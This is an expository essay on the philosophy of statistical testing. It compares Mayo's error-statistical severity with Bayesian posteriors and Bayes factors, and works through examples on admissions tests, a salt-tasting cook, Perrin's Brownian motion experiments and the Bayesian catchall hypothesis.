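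Mayo's most effective reply is that if we follow Howson's advice, the test cannot change our conclusion. If Mary fails, she is certainly not ready, and if she passes, she is still probably not ready. Anyone who accepts whichever hypothesis is more probable will therefore conclude that she is not ready whatever she scores, so "not ready" passes with severity 0.

In fairness to Howson, this conclusion is seldom wrong. Applied to all 100,000 students, it is wrong about 100 of them, while accepting every pass as proof of readiness would be wrong about 4,995. But all 100 are ready students, whom the test was meant to identify.

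A Bayesian can also use the scores to decide whom to test again. A college could give a second test to the 5,095 students who passed instead of to all 100,000. If unready students pass each further test 5 per cent of the time, independently of their earlier results, a second pass raises the probability of readiness to 0.29 and a third to 0.89. Mayo cites a report that only 2.5 per cent of women in their forties with abnormal mammograms have cancer, and suggests that on Howson's view follow-up tests would not have been warranted. This doesn't follow, because a 2.5 per cent chance of cancer can be ample reason for another scan.

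### Whether a high probability is enough

Achinstein makes the objection without accusing anyone of a fallacy. He thinks that evidence for a hypothesis should give us a good reason to believe it, and that a severe test doesn't provide one if it leaves the hypothesis very improbable. Dethier responds that Achinstein is assuming posterior probabilities are what we care about.

Dethier challenges that assumption with the example of a lottery that has 10,000 tickets and one winner. Before the draw, a ticket holder can be 99.99 per cent sure of losing. Many philosophers still deny that she knows she will lose, because she would believe the same thing if she held the winning ticket.

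Dethier connects this with error probabilities by imagining a man, John, who will throw away his lottery ticket if more than 10,000 tickets have been sold. The number sold doesn't depend on whether his ticket is the winner, so he is as likely to throw away a winning ticket as a losing one. His two error probabilities therefore add up to 1, as they would if he tossed a coin. When he does throw the ticket away, he is almost certainly right that it is worthless, but this high posterior probability doesn't measure how well his method distinguishes winning tickets from losing ones. Error probabilities do measure this, and his show that the method can't distinguish them at all.

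Concluding that Mary is unready, whatever she scores, has the same defect. Still, Dethier argues only that tracking the truth is necessary for knowledge, not sufficient. Mary's pass doesn't let us know that she is ready, because she probably isn't.

Severity therefore tells us how well a claim was tested, and Mayo is right that a posterior probability can't replace it, because the probability that Mary was unready was already 0.999 before she took any test. Howson and Achinstein are right about whether to believe the claim, at least where we have good reason to apply a base rate. Mayo's full severity principle withstands their objection if "good evidence" means strong support from this test, but not if it means sufficient reason to believe the claim. Their objection doesn't affect the weak principle, which says only that a poor test gives poor evidence.

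### Severity as risky prediction

Some Bayesians accept that they need an account of good testing as well as one of belief. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) proposes that a test is severe when a hypothesis makes a specific prediction that differs sharply from that of a stated rival. In an example borrowed from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one theory predicts rain in Turin on exactly three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh days only. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain would fit the first prediction and only one would fit the second, so success would be far more impressive for the second theory.

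They measure evidence by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Mary's pass has a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of "ready". This is strong evidence on the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, which shows again that a hypothesis can have strong evidence in its favor and still have a low posterior probability.

Their main example compares two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. A vague hypothesis says that treatment A succeeds less than half the time and treatment B more than half. A specific one says that A succeeds 20 to 30 per cent of the time and B 70 to 80 per cent. Each competes with a model in which every pair of success rates is equally probable. If a quarter of the patients on A and three quarters of those on B recover, the Bayes factors are:

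| Hypothesis | 4 patients per treatment | 20 patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Specific | 4.37 | 16.53 |

The specific hypothesis gains more from 8 patients than the vague one gains from 40. In this set-up, a hypothesis's Bayes factor is the probability that the success rates lie in its range given the data, divided by its prior probability. The vague hypothesis has a prior probability of 25 per cent, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4. The specific hypothesis has a prior probability of 1 per cent, so its limit is 100, but its Bayes factor also falls quickly towards zero if the results lie outside the predicted range.

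Van Dongen and colleagues also want researchers to calculate, before running a study, how often it would give misleading evidence. In one of their examples, a study with 36 people in each group would, if the effect were real, give misleading evidence for "no effect" 9.6 per cent of the time and inconclusive evidence 55 per cent of the time. They don't count this as a severe test. With 190 people in each group, the probability of misleading evidence is at most about 1 per cent, whether or not the effect is real.

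This account rewards informative hypotheses, which Mayo's severity figure doesn't do by itself. But a bold prediction is impressive only if the researcher made it before seeing the data.

### Mayo's case against Bayes factor tests

*Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a post on Mayo's blog, gives the basic objection: a hypothesis doesn't pass a severe test merely by making the data more probable than some rival does. Mayo extends the swan example in her 2025 article. Suppose 30 per cent of the swans in a sample are white. The hypothesis that 90 per cent of all swans are white still beats "all swans are black" by an infinite Bayes factor, because even one white swan is impossible if all are black. Yet 30 per cent would fit the data far better than 90 per cent. The Bayes factor doesn't reveal this unless the comparison includes a better hypothesis.

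Mayo also finds a contradiction in the attempt to combine Bayes factors with severity. Van Dongen and colleagues say that we have evidence for a claim if and only if its Bayes factor is high enough and the test had a low probability of giving misleading evidence for it. But they also say that the Bayesian assessment of the data is the same however severe the test was. If so, a poor test design can't weaken the evidence once the data have been collected. They can escape the contradiction by treating severity only as advice for planning studies. That advice is useful, but readers of a finished study can't use it to judge how well the study tested its conclusion.

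The difference matters when a researcher searches a failed drug trial for a group of patients who did well. The Bayes factor for the selected group is the same as if the researcher had named that group in advance. A Bayesian can give a low prior probability to the claim that the drug helps this group, but Mayo thinks the fault lies in the search. The claim that the drug helps older patients may be plausible, but a search that would have found some successful group even if the drug helped no one is still a bad test of it.

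Mayo's argument about optional stopping is too broad. She says that a researcher who keeps collecting data can always obtain a strong Bayes factor against a true null hypothesis. This is correct if the researcher keeps changing the alternative to match the observed average. But suppose the null hypothesis is a single value and the researcher fixes the alternative in advance, including the weight given to each of its values. If the null hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor against it then averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the researcher checks the data. Mayo discusses such a limit but unnecessarily restricts it to a choice between two single values.

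Her objection to the weights themselves is stronger, because changing them can reverse the result. Suppose 10,000 observations with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.0196, which is 1.96 standard errors above a null value of 0. If the alternative hypothesis gives the mean a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the data favor the null by about 15 to 1. If the alternative is that the mean is exactly 0.0196, the data favor the alternative by about 7 to 1. With the spread-out alternative, if the true mean were 0.02, about three samples in four would give a Bayes factor above 3 in favor of the false null. A Bayesian can fairly answer that 0.02 is much closer to 0 than to most of the values under the alternative, but then the result is evidence that any effect is small, not that it is zero.

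Mayo recommends that researchers who report a Bayes factor also report how severely their claim has passed, even if they can only do so in words. Howson's example shows that error statisticians should similarly report a base rate alongside the severity if they know one that applies to the case.

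## Claims with many rivals

In Mary's college admissions test, every student who wasn't ready had the same 5 per cent chance of passing, so it was easy to say how probable a pass would be if the claim were false. But most claims can be false in several ways, and a test may detect some of them far better than others.

Suppose an unlabelled jar contains a white powder, and the claim is that the powder is table salt. A cook tastes a pinch, and the claim passes if she says it is salt. Suppose the only other possibilities are sugar, baking soda and potassium chloride, a salt substitute. The cook always recognizes table salt. She would mistake sugar for salt with probability 0.02, baking soda with probability 0.05 and potassium chloride with probability 0.90.

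The denial of the claim is a disjunction, a statement of the form "H1 or H2 or H3", which is true if at least one of its parts is true. So there are three answers to the question of how probable a pass is if the powder isn't salt, one for each of the other powders. To get a single answer, we have to average them, weighting each rival by its probability given that the claim is false:

P(pass | not-H) = P(pass | H1) P(H1 | not-H) + P(pass | H2) P(H2 | not-H) + P(pass | H3) P(H3 | not-H)

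The weights add up to 1, and they depend on the kitchen. Potassium chloride is unusual in most kitchens but common where someone is on a low-sodium diet:

| | Sugar | Baking soda | Potassium chloride | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | | |
| Weights, ordinary kitchen | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Weights, low-sodium kitchen | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

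A Bayesian who gives the claim a prior probability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.90 after a pass in the ordinary kitchen, but only to 0.58 after a pass in the low-sodium kitchen, although the cook's palate is the same in both.

Someone could find out these weights by looking in a few hundred kitchens, and an error statistician could then use them. But for rival laws of gravity there is nothing to survey, so a frequentist has no weights. This is why Mayo looks at each rival separately and lets the one that would pass most often determine the figure:

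Severity of H = 1 − the highest of P(pass; H1), P(pass; H2) and P(pass; H3)

The cook's test has a severity of 0.98 against sugar, 0.95 against baking soda and 0.10 against potassium chloride. The claim that the powder is salt therefore has a severity of 0.10 in either kitchen.

### What each method costs

Averaging can hide a serious weakness in a test. The figure of 0.12 for the ordinary kitchen looks fairly good because the average gives little weight to the one powder that the cook can hardly tell from salt. If the weights are wrong, the average is wrong too, and people who disagree about the weights will disagree about how good the test was.

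The worst case has the opposite fault of ignoring how plausible a rival is. Suppose that only one in a thousand of the jars without salt contains potassium chloride. The average probability of a false pass is then about 0.03, but the severity is still 0.10. The severity correctly describes what the cook can distinguish, but anyone deciding whether to put the powder in the soup should also consider how rare potassium chloride is.

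The worst case is useful for deciding what to test next. Sodium compounds turn a flame yellow, and potassium compounds turn it lilac. Suppose impurities make potassium chloride give a yellow flame 3 per cent of the time. A flame test alone would be useless for our claim, since baking soda also contains sodium and would always pass. But if the results of the tasting and the flame test are independent, potassium chloride would pass both with probability 0.90 × 0.03, or about 0.03, baking soda with probability 0.05, and sugar with probability 0.02 at most. The claim that the powder is salt then has a severity of 0.95, compared with 0.10 on the tasting alone and 0 on the flame test alone.

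### Ordered rivals and incomplete lists

When the rivals are values of a single parameter, as in the water example, we can put them in order, and one calculation at the boundary of the claim covers them all. Sugar, baking soda and potassium chloride have no such order. The cook might rarely mistake sugar or baking soda for salt but often mistake potassium chloride for it, so we have to check each powder separately.

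Even with ordered rivals, a claim that is too exact will fail Mayo's requirement. Suppose a test passes the claim that the water's true mean temperature is exactly 151 degrees whenever the observed average lies within two standard errors of 151. If the true mean were 151.001 degrees, the claim would still pass about 95 per cent of the time, so its severity is only about 0.05. Mayo replies that a difference of a thousandth of a unit seldom matters, and that when it does, the test is too insensitive. This seems right, but it means the test supports only the claim that the mean is near 151 degrees, and the tester has to specify how near.

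An incomplete list of rivals is a more serious problem. A cook who had never heard of potassium chloride would list only sugar and baking soda, and would report a severity of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.10. Leaving out a rival can never make the worst case look worse, so a severity calculated from an incomplete list is only an upper limit. An average can err in either direction, because the missing rival may be one that the test would easily have detected. Unstated rivals raise further difficulties for both methods, but some difficulties arise even when we know every rival.

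### When the claim itself is a disjunction

The tasting is a good test of a weaker claim that the powder is either salt or potassium chloride. The only remaining rivals are sugar and baking soda, so this claim passes with severity 0.95. But "salt" alone has a severity of only 0.10, and "potassium chloride" alone has a severity of 0, because the cook would always have said "salt" if the powder had been salt.

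The claim that one of two hypotheses is true can pass a test with high severity even when each hypothesis alone has low severity. This is because severity measures how well the test distinguished a claim from its rivals, and the two hypotheses can be each other's rivals. Probabilities can't behave this way. If two hypotheses exclude each other and the probability that one of them is true is 0.95, at least one must have a probability of 0.475 or more.

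Adding a possibility to a claim removes a rival, so severity can only stay the same or rise. The claim "salt, potassium chloride or baking soda" passes with severity 0.98. A claim that listed all four powders would have no rivals, but it would not narrow down what is in the jar.

Mayo's first condition is that the result agree with the claim, but it is less obvious what this means when the claim is a disjunction. Mayo and Spanos leave the question open in *The Error-Statistical Philosophy*. Their usual minimum is that the result be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. This runs into the problem we started with, because when a claim covers many values, the probability of the result if the claim is true is not a single number either.

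Mayo suggests using distances instead, so that a result agrees with the claim that a success rate is above 0.6 if it is further from the alternative than from "any" single rate the claim includes. Suppose the observed rate is 0.7. It is 0.1 from 0.6, the nearest rate outside the claim, but 0.3 from 1, which the claim includes. So if "any" means "every", a result of 0.7 would not agree with "above 0.6", which is absurd. The suggestion works if "any" means "at least one", since the claim includes 0.7 itself. This amounts to comparing the best-fitting rate inside the claim with the best-fitting rate outside it, which requires no weights for either group.

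On this reading, a disjunction can agree with the data even if only one of its parts does. If we added powdered chalk to "salt or potassium chloride", the longer claim would still pass with severity 0.95, although the cook's verdict doesn't support chalk.

The tea-tasting test has the same structure. The claim that the taster does better than guessing covers every way she might do so, such as tasting the difference, noticing that the cups are different colours, or having paranormal powers. Sixty right answers out of 100 support "better than guessing" with severity 0.97. But a taster with a good palate and no paranormal powers could easily have scored just as well, so the paranormal claim has hardly been tested. Mayo concludes that a hypothesis which entails a well-tested claim need not be well tested itself. Support for a claim does extend to its consequences, because if a consequence is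 false, so is the claim.

### Popper's severity and Grünbaum's objection

Popper's account of severe tests covers only part of not-H, the rivals that scientists already know about. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, reduces that account to two conditions: the hypothesis must predict the result, and its existing rivals must either fail to predict it or predict something else.

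Popper told Mayo privately that he meant the stricter version, which requires the rivals to predict a different result. The looser version would be far too easy to satisfy. Someone could take any existing theory that makes no prediction about the result, add a prediction that the result will occur, and present the combination as a new theory that has passed a severe test.

Even the stricter version gives the wrong result for the jar of powder. If the only rivals the cook knows of are sugar and baking soda, the tasting satisfies both conditions for "salt", because salt should taste salty and they should not. Yet the jar could easily contain potassium chloride, which also tastes salty.

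The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made this objection in general form in 1978. When a hypothesis passes one of Popper's tests, the result refutes the known rivals that predicted otherwise. But every hypothesis that entails the result survives, and Popper accepted that there are infinitely many of these. The hypothesis that passed is only one of them, and the logic of the test gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

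Popper had written that we should expect a false theory to fail tests of this kind. Grünbaum replied that Popper had no right to expect this. We can expect the theory to fail if one of its known rivals is true, but a true hypothesis that nobody has thought of may predict the same result as the theory. Requiring scientists to state their hypothesis before they see the data doesn't help, since the unknown truth would still have produced the same data.

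Popper had two possible defences. First, he insisted that a result corroborates a theory only if it comes from a sincere attempt to refute the theory, though he admitted that nobody can write a formal rule for sincerity. But the cook could sincerely try to prove that the powder isn't salt and still be unable to taste the difference. Second, he denied that passing a test ever justifies relying on a theory in future. If he held to that consistently, Grünbaum's objection would not count against him, but passing a severe test would then give us no evidence for anything.

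Mayo adds that a hypothesis can fit a result that contradicts its existing rivals and still not have been well tested, because the test may not have checked the ways the hypothesis could be wrong. Suppose some people claim that chemotherapy is useless against a certain cancer and that only a new form of laetrile, a compound made from apricot kernels, can cure it. A trial of a chemotherapy drug finds no improvement in remission rates. The laetrile hypothesis predicted this result, which contradicts the hypothesis that the drug works, so the laetrile hypothesis passes a severe test in Popper's sense. But nobody in the trial took laetrile, so the result would have been the same if laetrile were worthless, and by Mayo's criterion the severity is zero.

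Popper's conditions are also too easy for the first explanation of a new phenomenon to meet. No existing rival predicts anything different, so the explanation only has to fit the data. Mayo points out that we should be especially suspicious at this stage, because there may be many explanations nobody has tried yet.

Mayo's criterion avoids these results because it depends on what would happen if the claim were false, whether or not anyone has proposed the alternative. However, it requires high severity against unlisted rivals without specifying how to achieve it. Mayo proposes dividing the possible rivals into groups and looking for a test that would exclude a whole group at once.

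### Perrin's experiments

Her main example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the ceaseless, irregular movement of microscopic particles suspended in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown, who discovered it in 1827, first thought the particles were alive, but then found that inorganic ones moved the same way. According to the kinetic theory, the liquid consists of constantly moving molecules, which move a small enough particle by striking it unevenly from different sides. Others thought the cause might be vibration, light, evaporation or differences in temperature.

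For many years, experimenters tried to test the molecular explanation by measuring how fast the particles moved. Their measurements implied energies about 100,000 times too small, because a particle changes direction too often for anyone to follow its real path. In 1905 Einstein avoided this problem with a theory that predicts how far a particle will be from its starting point after a time t, whatever path it took. Marian von Smoluchowski developed the theory independently. Along any one direction, the displacement should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2Dt, where D measures how quickly the particles spread out. A particle should therefore typically get only twice as far in four times the time. According to *Brownian Motion*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, Perrin's doctoral student Chaudesaigues tested this formula in 1908 and found excellent agreement,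 contrary to Henri's earlier results.

Because D depends on particle size, Perrin needed grains of nearly the same size. He used gamboge, a dried plant latex that forms tiny spheres when rubbed in water. He spent several months separating a kilogram of it by size in a centrifuge to get a few tenths of a gram of suitable grains. To avoid favoring the more visible grains, he followed whichever one first appeared in the center of the microscope's field.

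In one test, Perrin used 500 displacements, each over 30 seconds. On paper, he shifted them all to a common starting point and counted how many ended in each of nine rings around it, as if they were shots at a target:

| Ring, from the centre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 32 | 83 | 107 | 105 | 75 | 50 | 27 | 14 | 7 |
| Found | 34 | 78 | 106 | 103 | 75 | 49 | 30 | 17 | 9 |

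If the predicted distribution is correct, chance alone would produce a worse fit than this more than nine times in ten.

Perrin then used the spread of the displacements to estimate Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in 2 grams of hydrogen or the equivalent quantity of any other substance. Einstein's theory gives

D = RT / (6πaζN)

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, a the radius of the grains and ζ the viscosity of the liquid. Perrin could measure everything except N, so each experiment yielded an estimate of it. Earlier work on gases had suggested a value of about 70 × 10²². Perrin and his colleagues deliberately varied the conditions, using liquids of very different viscosity and grains whose masses differed by a factor of more than 15,000. Their seven estimates ranged from 55 to 80 × 10²², with an average of almost exactly 70.

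Mayo argues that such good agreement would have been very improbable if the true value were not close to 70 × 10²², because varying the conditions would make errors in different directions cancel out. But the modern value is about 60 × 10²², and Perrin reported one estimate of 69 × 10²² as accurate to within 3 per cent. Varying the conditions couldn't cancel an error that affected all the experiments in the same direction. The experiments excluded values ten times larger or smaller, so they supported a claim about the approximate number of molecules, but they did not test the exact figure as severely as they seemed to.

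### Eliminating rivals by a shared feature

Mayo presents the ring test as part of the case against causes outside the liquid, such as vibration, but by itself it would be weak evidence against them. Irregular shaking that pushed all the grains the same way at each moment could still give each grain normally distributed displacements over time. It would be a strange coincidence, however, if shaking also produced the amount of movement that the kinetic theory predicted for such different grains.

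Other researchers had already excluded many outside causes one at a time. *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) describes experiments that the physicist Gouy published in 1888. Gouy found that the particles moved just as much at night in the country as by day near a busy street, so passing traffic was not responsible. The movement also did not change noticeably when he gave the liquid plenty of time to reach an even temperature or cut the light to a thousandth of its strength.

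Such experiments exclude only the causes someone has thought to test. To exclude the rest, we need a feature they would all share. Mayo compares this to ruling out every murder suspect over six feet tall without investigating each one. If a camera shows the killer walking upright under a beam six feet off the ground, the police can exclude everyone taller, including people they have never heard of.

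Perrin relied on whether neighbouring particles move together. The motion of dust in a sunbeam looks a little like Brownian motion, but neighbouring specks generally move in the same direction because the same air current carries them. Any cause outside the liquid should likewise push neighbouring particles the same way. Yet Brownian particles move independently even when they pass close to one another.

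We can put a limit on how often an argument of this kind would go wrong. For any outside cause, observers could fail to see coordination either because the cause didn't produce any or because they missed it. So

P(no coordination seen; outside cause) ≤ P(no coordination; outside cause) + P(observers miss it; coordination present)

Suppose that every outside cause would coordinate the particles with a probability of at least 0.99, and that observers would miss the coordination with a probability of at most 0.02. The left-hand side is then at most 0.03 for every outside cause, so the claim that the cause is not outside the liquid passes with a severity of at least 0.97. We can calculate this without listing the outside causes or weighting them, because the bound holds for each one and an average of numbers no greater than 0.03 can't exceed 0.03. The choice between averaging and taking the worst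 case therefore no longer matters much for these rivals.

The argument assumes, first, that observers would have noticed coordination if there had been any. There was good evidence for this, because when experimenters deliberately shook the apparatus, they saw general currents in the liquid and could easily distinguish them from the irregular movement of the grains. They might have missed very slight coordination, but an outside cause that coordinated the grains only slightly would explain only a small part of their movement.

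It also assumes that "inside the liquid" is a narrow enough answer to be useful, but that claim is itself a disjunction. The cause could have been something in the grains rather than the molecules around them. Against this, Perrin could cite experiments showing that grains of the same size moved equally briskly in the same liquid, whatever they were made of. He also had the measurements of displacement, which tested the molecular explanation itself.

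The hardest assumption to check is that every outside cause would push neighbouring grains in the same direction. Vibrations and currents do this because they extend over distances much larger than the gap between two grains. But an outside cause could also act on each grain separately, as light might if it heated each grain unevenly and drove neighbouring grains in different directions. Uncoordinated motion would not rule this out, so Gouy's experiment with dimmed light was still necessary. Nobody could do such an experiment for an outside cause that nobody had thought of, so the figure of 0.99 would have to be based on the physicists' general knowledge of how outside disturbances move things in a liquid.

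## The Bayesian catchall: rivals nobody has stated

A Bayesian in Perrin's position would have wanted to know how probable it was that molecules cause Brownian motion. To calculate this, she would have needed a prior probability for the hypothesis that the cause was something nobody had thought of, and the probability of Perrin's results if that hypothesis were true.

This hypothesis is called the catchall. Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, credits the name to Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century debate over whether light consists of particles or waves. The two theories exclude each other, but both could be false, so the list of hypotheses is complete only with a third, that neither theory is true. This third hypothesis is a disjunction of every other theory of light, including those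 that nobody takes seriously or has thought of yet.

If H has one stated rival, R, and C is the catchall, Bayes' theorem becomes

P(H | x) = P(x | H) P(H) / [P(x | H) P(H) + P(x | R) P(R) + P(x | C) P(C)]

The catchall appears only in the last term of the denominator. P(C) is its prior probability, and P(x | C), the catchall factor, is the probability of the evidence if the catchall is true.

Suppose H, the rival and the catchall have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the evidence has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.05 if the rival is true. The posterior probabilities then depend on the catchall factor:

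| Catchall factor | Posterior of H | Posterior of the rival | Posterior of the catchall | Odds of H against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 | 22.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.038 | 0.096 | 22.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.789 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 22.5 to 1 |

In this example the evidence favors H whatever the factor is, because even the lowest posterior is well above the prior of 0.5. But suppose the catchall had a prior of 0.9, and H and the rival shared the remaining 0.1 in the same proportion as before. H would then start at 0.056, and its posterior could be anywhere from 0.053 to 0.957, so without the factor we couldn't tell whether the evidence counted for H or against it.

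### Why the factor is hard to assign

We can often calculate how probable a result is on a stated theory, as with a fair coin, or estimate it from records. A doctor may know, for example, that a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 90 per cent of patients with a disease. For the catchall, the probability of the result is a weighted average over all the theories it contains, like the average for the white powders. For most of these theories, we know neither how probable the result is on the theory nor the theory's weight.

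Some of the unstated theories would predict the evidence with certainty, but we can't infer anything about the average from this. Salmon concludes that nobody can evaluate the factor, because that would require guessing how science will develop.

The physicist David Brewster gave what now looks like a good example in 1831. He had found that certain gases remove very precise colors from sunlight, leaving dark lines in its spectrum. According to the wave theory, light travelled through an invisible ether, and Brewster couldn't see how the ether in a gas could stop one wave while letting through another of almost the same length. He couldn't explain the lines in terms of particles either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catchall looked very strong at this point, since the lines are closely connected with the structure of atoms and helped to overthrow classical physics. But in 1831 nobody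 could have calculated how probable dark lines were if both theories were false.

Salmon points out that a Bayesian can't avoid the catchall factor by judging how surprising the evidence is and so estimating the whole denominator at once, because the denominator still includes the catchall. In the example above, H and the rival contribute 0.47 to the denominator, and the catchall can add at most 0.1. Someone who estimates the total at 0.50 leaves 0.03 for the catchall, and so has implicitly assigned a catchall factor of 0.3.

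The statistician George Barnard raised the problem with L. J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962. Mayo reproduces part of it in a blog post, *G.A. Barnard*. The probabilities of hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and Barnard thought nobody could list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Savage answered that we can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be particularly vague, but thought "something else" usually had a very small probability. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads, given "something else". Nobody knows, because only a well-defined hypothesis gives the data a probability.

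Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called this a red herring. He said that a posterior probability concerns only the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if someone thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, we bring it in. The statistician M. S. Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then have a prior probability of zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley replied that he gave unstated hypotheses a prior of ε, the usual symbol for a small quantity. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1 and added that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance."

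Barnard also argued that probabilities based on different lists of hypotheses aren't comparable. Suppose that experiments on two pennies each give a probability of one third that the penny is unbiased, assuming that one of the stated hypotheses is true. Lindley said that he would bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. But if "something else" has a posterior probability of 0.01 for the first penny and 0.6 for the second, the overall probabilities that the pennies are unbiased are 0.33 and 0.13, so the second bet is bad. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet that would count only if one of the stated hypotheses was true. Such a bet makes sense, but it doesn't help someone who has to act whether or not the list is complete.

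### Giving the catchall a small prior

Savage's reply works if the catchall's prior is small compared with how well the stated hypotheses predicted the evidence. Suppose we reduce that prior from 0.1 to 0.001 in the example and divide the remaining probability between H and its rival in the same proportion as before. The posterior of H is then about 0.96 whatever the catchall factor is.

Now suppose the evidence is 10,000 times less probable on both stated hypotheses, with probability 0.00009 if H is true and 0.000005 if the rival is. H is still 22.5 times as probable as the rival, but its posterior can now be anything from 0.05 to 0.96, even though the catchall's prior is only one in a thousand.

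Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, give a more extreme example. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, starting again after 26 tails in a row, and then fills an urn with 10¹⁵ balls. If the first head came on the first toss, every ball is labelled A except one, which is labelled Z. If it came on the second toss, every ball is labelled B except one Z, and so on up to Y on the 25th. If it came on the 26th toss, every ball is labelled Z. "Theory A" (the first case) therefore has a prior probability of about 0.5, and "theory Z" (the last) has one of about 1.5 in 100 million.

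You draw one ball at random, and its label is Z. This draw had a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵ under every theory except Z, so theory Z is now almost certainly true. The posterior of theory A is about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints a figure ten times larger, but this one follows from the paper's own numbers.) If you had simplified the calculation by leaving out theories X, Y and Z, which have a combined prior of about one in ten million, the posterior of theory A would have been 0.5, the same as its prior.

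The omission can matter even though it hardly changes the probability of drawing a Z if theory A is false. That probability is about 3 in 100 million with all the theories included and 10⁻¹⁵ without the last three. Fitelson and Thomason prove that leaving out very improbable theories always makes only a tiny absolute difference. But the posterior depends on ratios, and the first probability is about 30 million times the second.

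Fitelson and Thomason's other example is closer to the problem of unstated rivals. Suppose we are 99.9999 per cent sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and then every photograph and measurement from space indicates that it has four corners joined by nearly straight edges. They give the theory that the Earth is a tetrahedron a prior of one in ten million. The probability that the Earth is a sphere should then fall to about 0.001, but someone who left the tetrahedron out of the calculation, as everyone would have before the photographs, would still put it at 0.99999.

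Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can ignore very improbable theories only if at least one theory we keep makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if no theory we leave out does. We can check the first condition, but we can't check the second for theories nobody has stated. The first condition isn't quite strict enough, because a theory that predicts the evidence perfectly doesn't help if its prior is even smaller than the catchall's.

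A safer check is to multiply each stated theory's prior by the probability it gives the evidence, add up the results, and compare the total with the catchall's prior. In the original example, the total is 0.47 and the catchall's prior is 0.1, so the unknown factor can lower the posterior of H by at most about 18 per cent of its value (0.1/0.57). In the urn example, the total for theories A to W is 10⁻¹⁵, far less than the prior of the theories left out.

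So a small prior justifies ignoring the catchall when the evidence is roughly what the stated theories led us to expect. It doesn't when the evidence is surprising under all of them, which is also when scientists are most likely to need a new theory. Fitelson and Thomason note that many scientists recognize such situations and take the implausible theory seriously. Ignoring the catchall in these situations matters more for philosophers who use Bayes' theorem to reconstruct episodes in the history of science.

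The catchall's prior may also need to be larger than Savage thought. He may well be right about many everyday measurements. But according to Salmon, Shimony thought the history of science supports fairly low priors for the stated theories and a fairly high one for the catchall, because the theory that eventually succeeded was often one nobody had thought of at the time.

### Explaining why scientists blame their assumptions

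The philosopher Geoffrey Hellman defended the Bayesian programme in 1997 by arguing that it explains why some generally successful scientific practices make sense. One is blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption, such as one about the instruments, when the theory itself is well confirmed. Another is preferring varied data to more data of the same kind.

An example shows how the explanation of the first practice works and where it depends on the catchall. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.9, an auxiliary assumption has a probability of 0.6, and the two are independent. Together they rule out a result that then occurs, so at least one of them is false. If the result had a probability of 0.05 under each of the three remaining combinations of true and false, the theory's probability would fall only from 0.9 to 0.78, while the assumption's would fall from 0.6 to 0.13. The Bayesian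 would therefore blame the assumption, as most scientists would.

But "the theory is false" covers every theory that nobody has stated. If those theories would have made the result certain, and we keep the figure of 0.05 for the case where only the assumption is false, the probability of the theory falls to 0.15 and that of the assumption only to 0.51, so the blame now lies mainly with the theory. Fitelson and Thomason say that many of the cases they know of in which Bayesians ignore implausible theories come from discussions of this problem.

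Kruse (1999), in *Beyond Bayesianism*, objects that Hellman's explanation needs, besides suitable numbers, a reason to believe that scientists' priors will generally have the values that justify the practice. The calculation is useful because it shows what scientists would have to believe for the practice to be reasonable. But it doesn't show that these beliefs are justified, and the catchall factor is one of the hardest to justify.

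Laudan (1997) replies to Hellman and Mayo that a theory's ability to solve empirical problems should matter most to scientists, more than whether the theory is true or probable, and that both of them neglect it. We can count the problems a theory has solved without a catchall. But we can't tell from the count how far to rely on the theory for a new prediction, since an unstated theory might solve the same problems and predict something different.

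### Comparing only the stated theories

Salmon avoids the factor by asking which of two theories is more probable instead of how probable either one is. Both posteriors have the same denominator, so when we divide one by the other, the denominator cancels, and the catchall goes with it:

P(H | x) / P(R | x) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(x | H) / P(x | R)]

In our example this is 1.25 × 18, or 22.5, which is why the last column of the table never changes.

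Salmon thinks this suits the way scientists choose theories. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had argued that scientists never completely abandon an old theory until they have a new one to replace it, so they are always comparing at least two. Under the formula, someone who starts out thinking H ten times as probable as R should prefer R once the evidence is more than ten times as probable on R as on H. Evidence that both theories entail can never change anyone's preference between them.

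Even for a stated theory, the probability of the evidence can be hard to work out. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, but sixteenth-century astronomers could see no shift. How much this counted against Copernicus depended on how far away the stars were, which nobody knew. Salmon's solution is to add an explicit assumption to the theory, in this case that the stars are extremely distant. The combined theory predicts no visible shift, but it has a lower prior because the assumption seemed implausible at the time.

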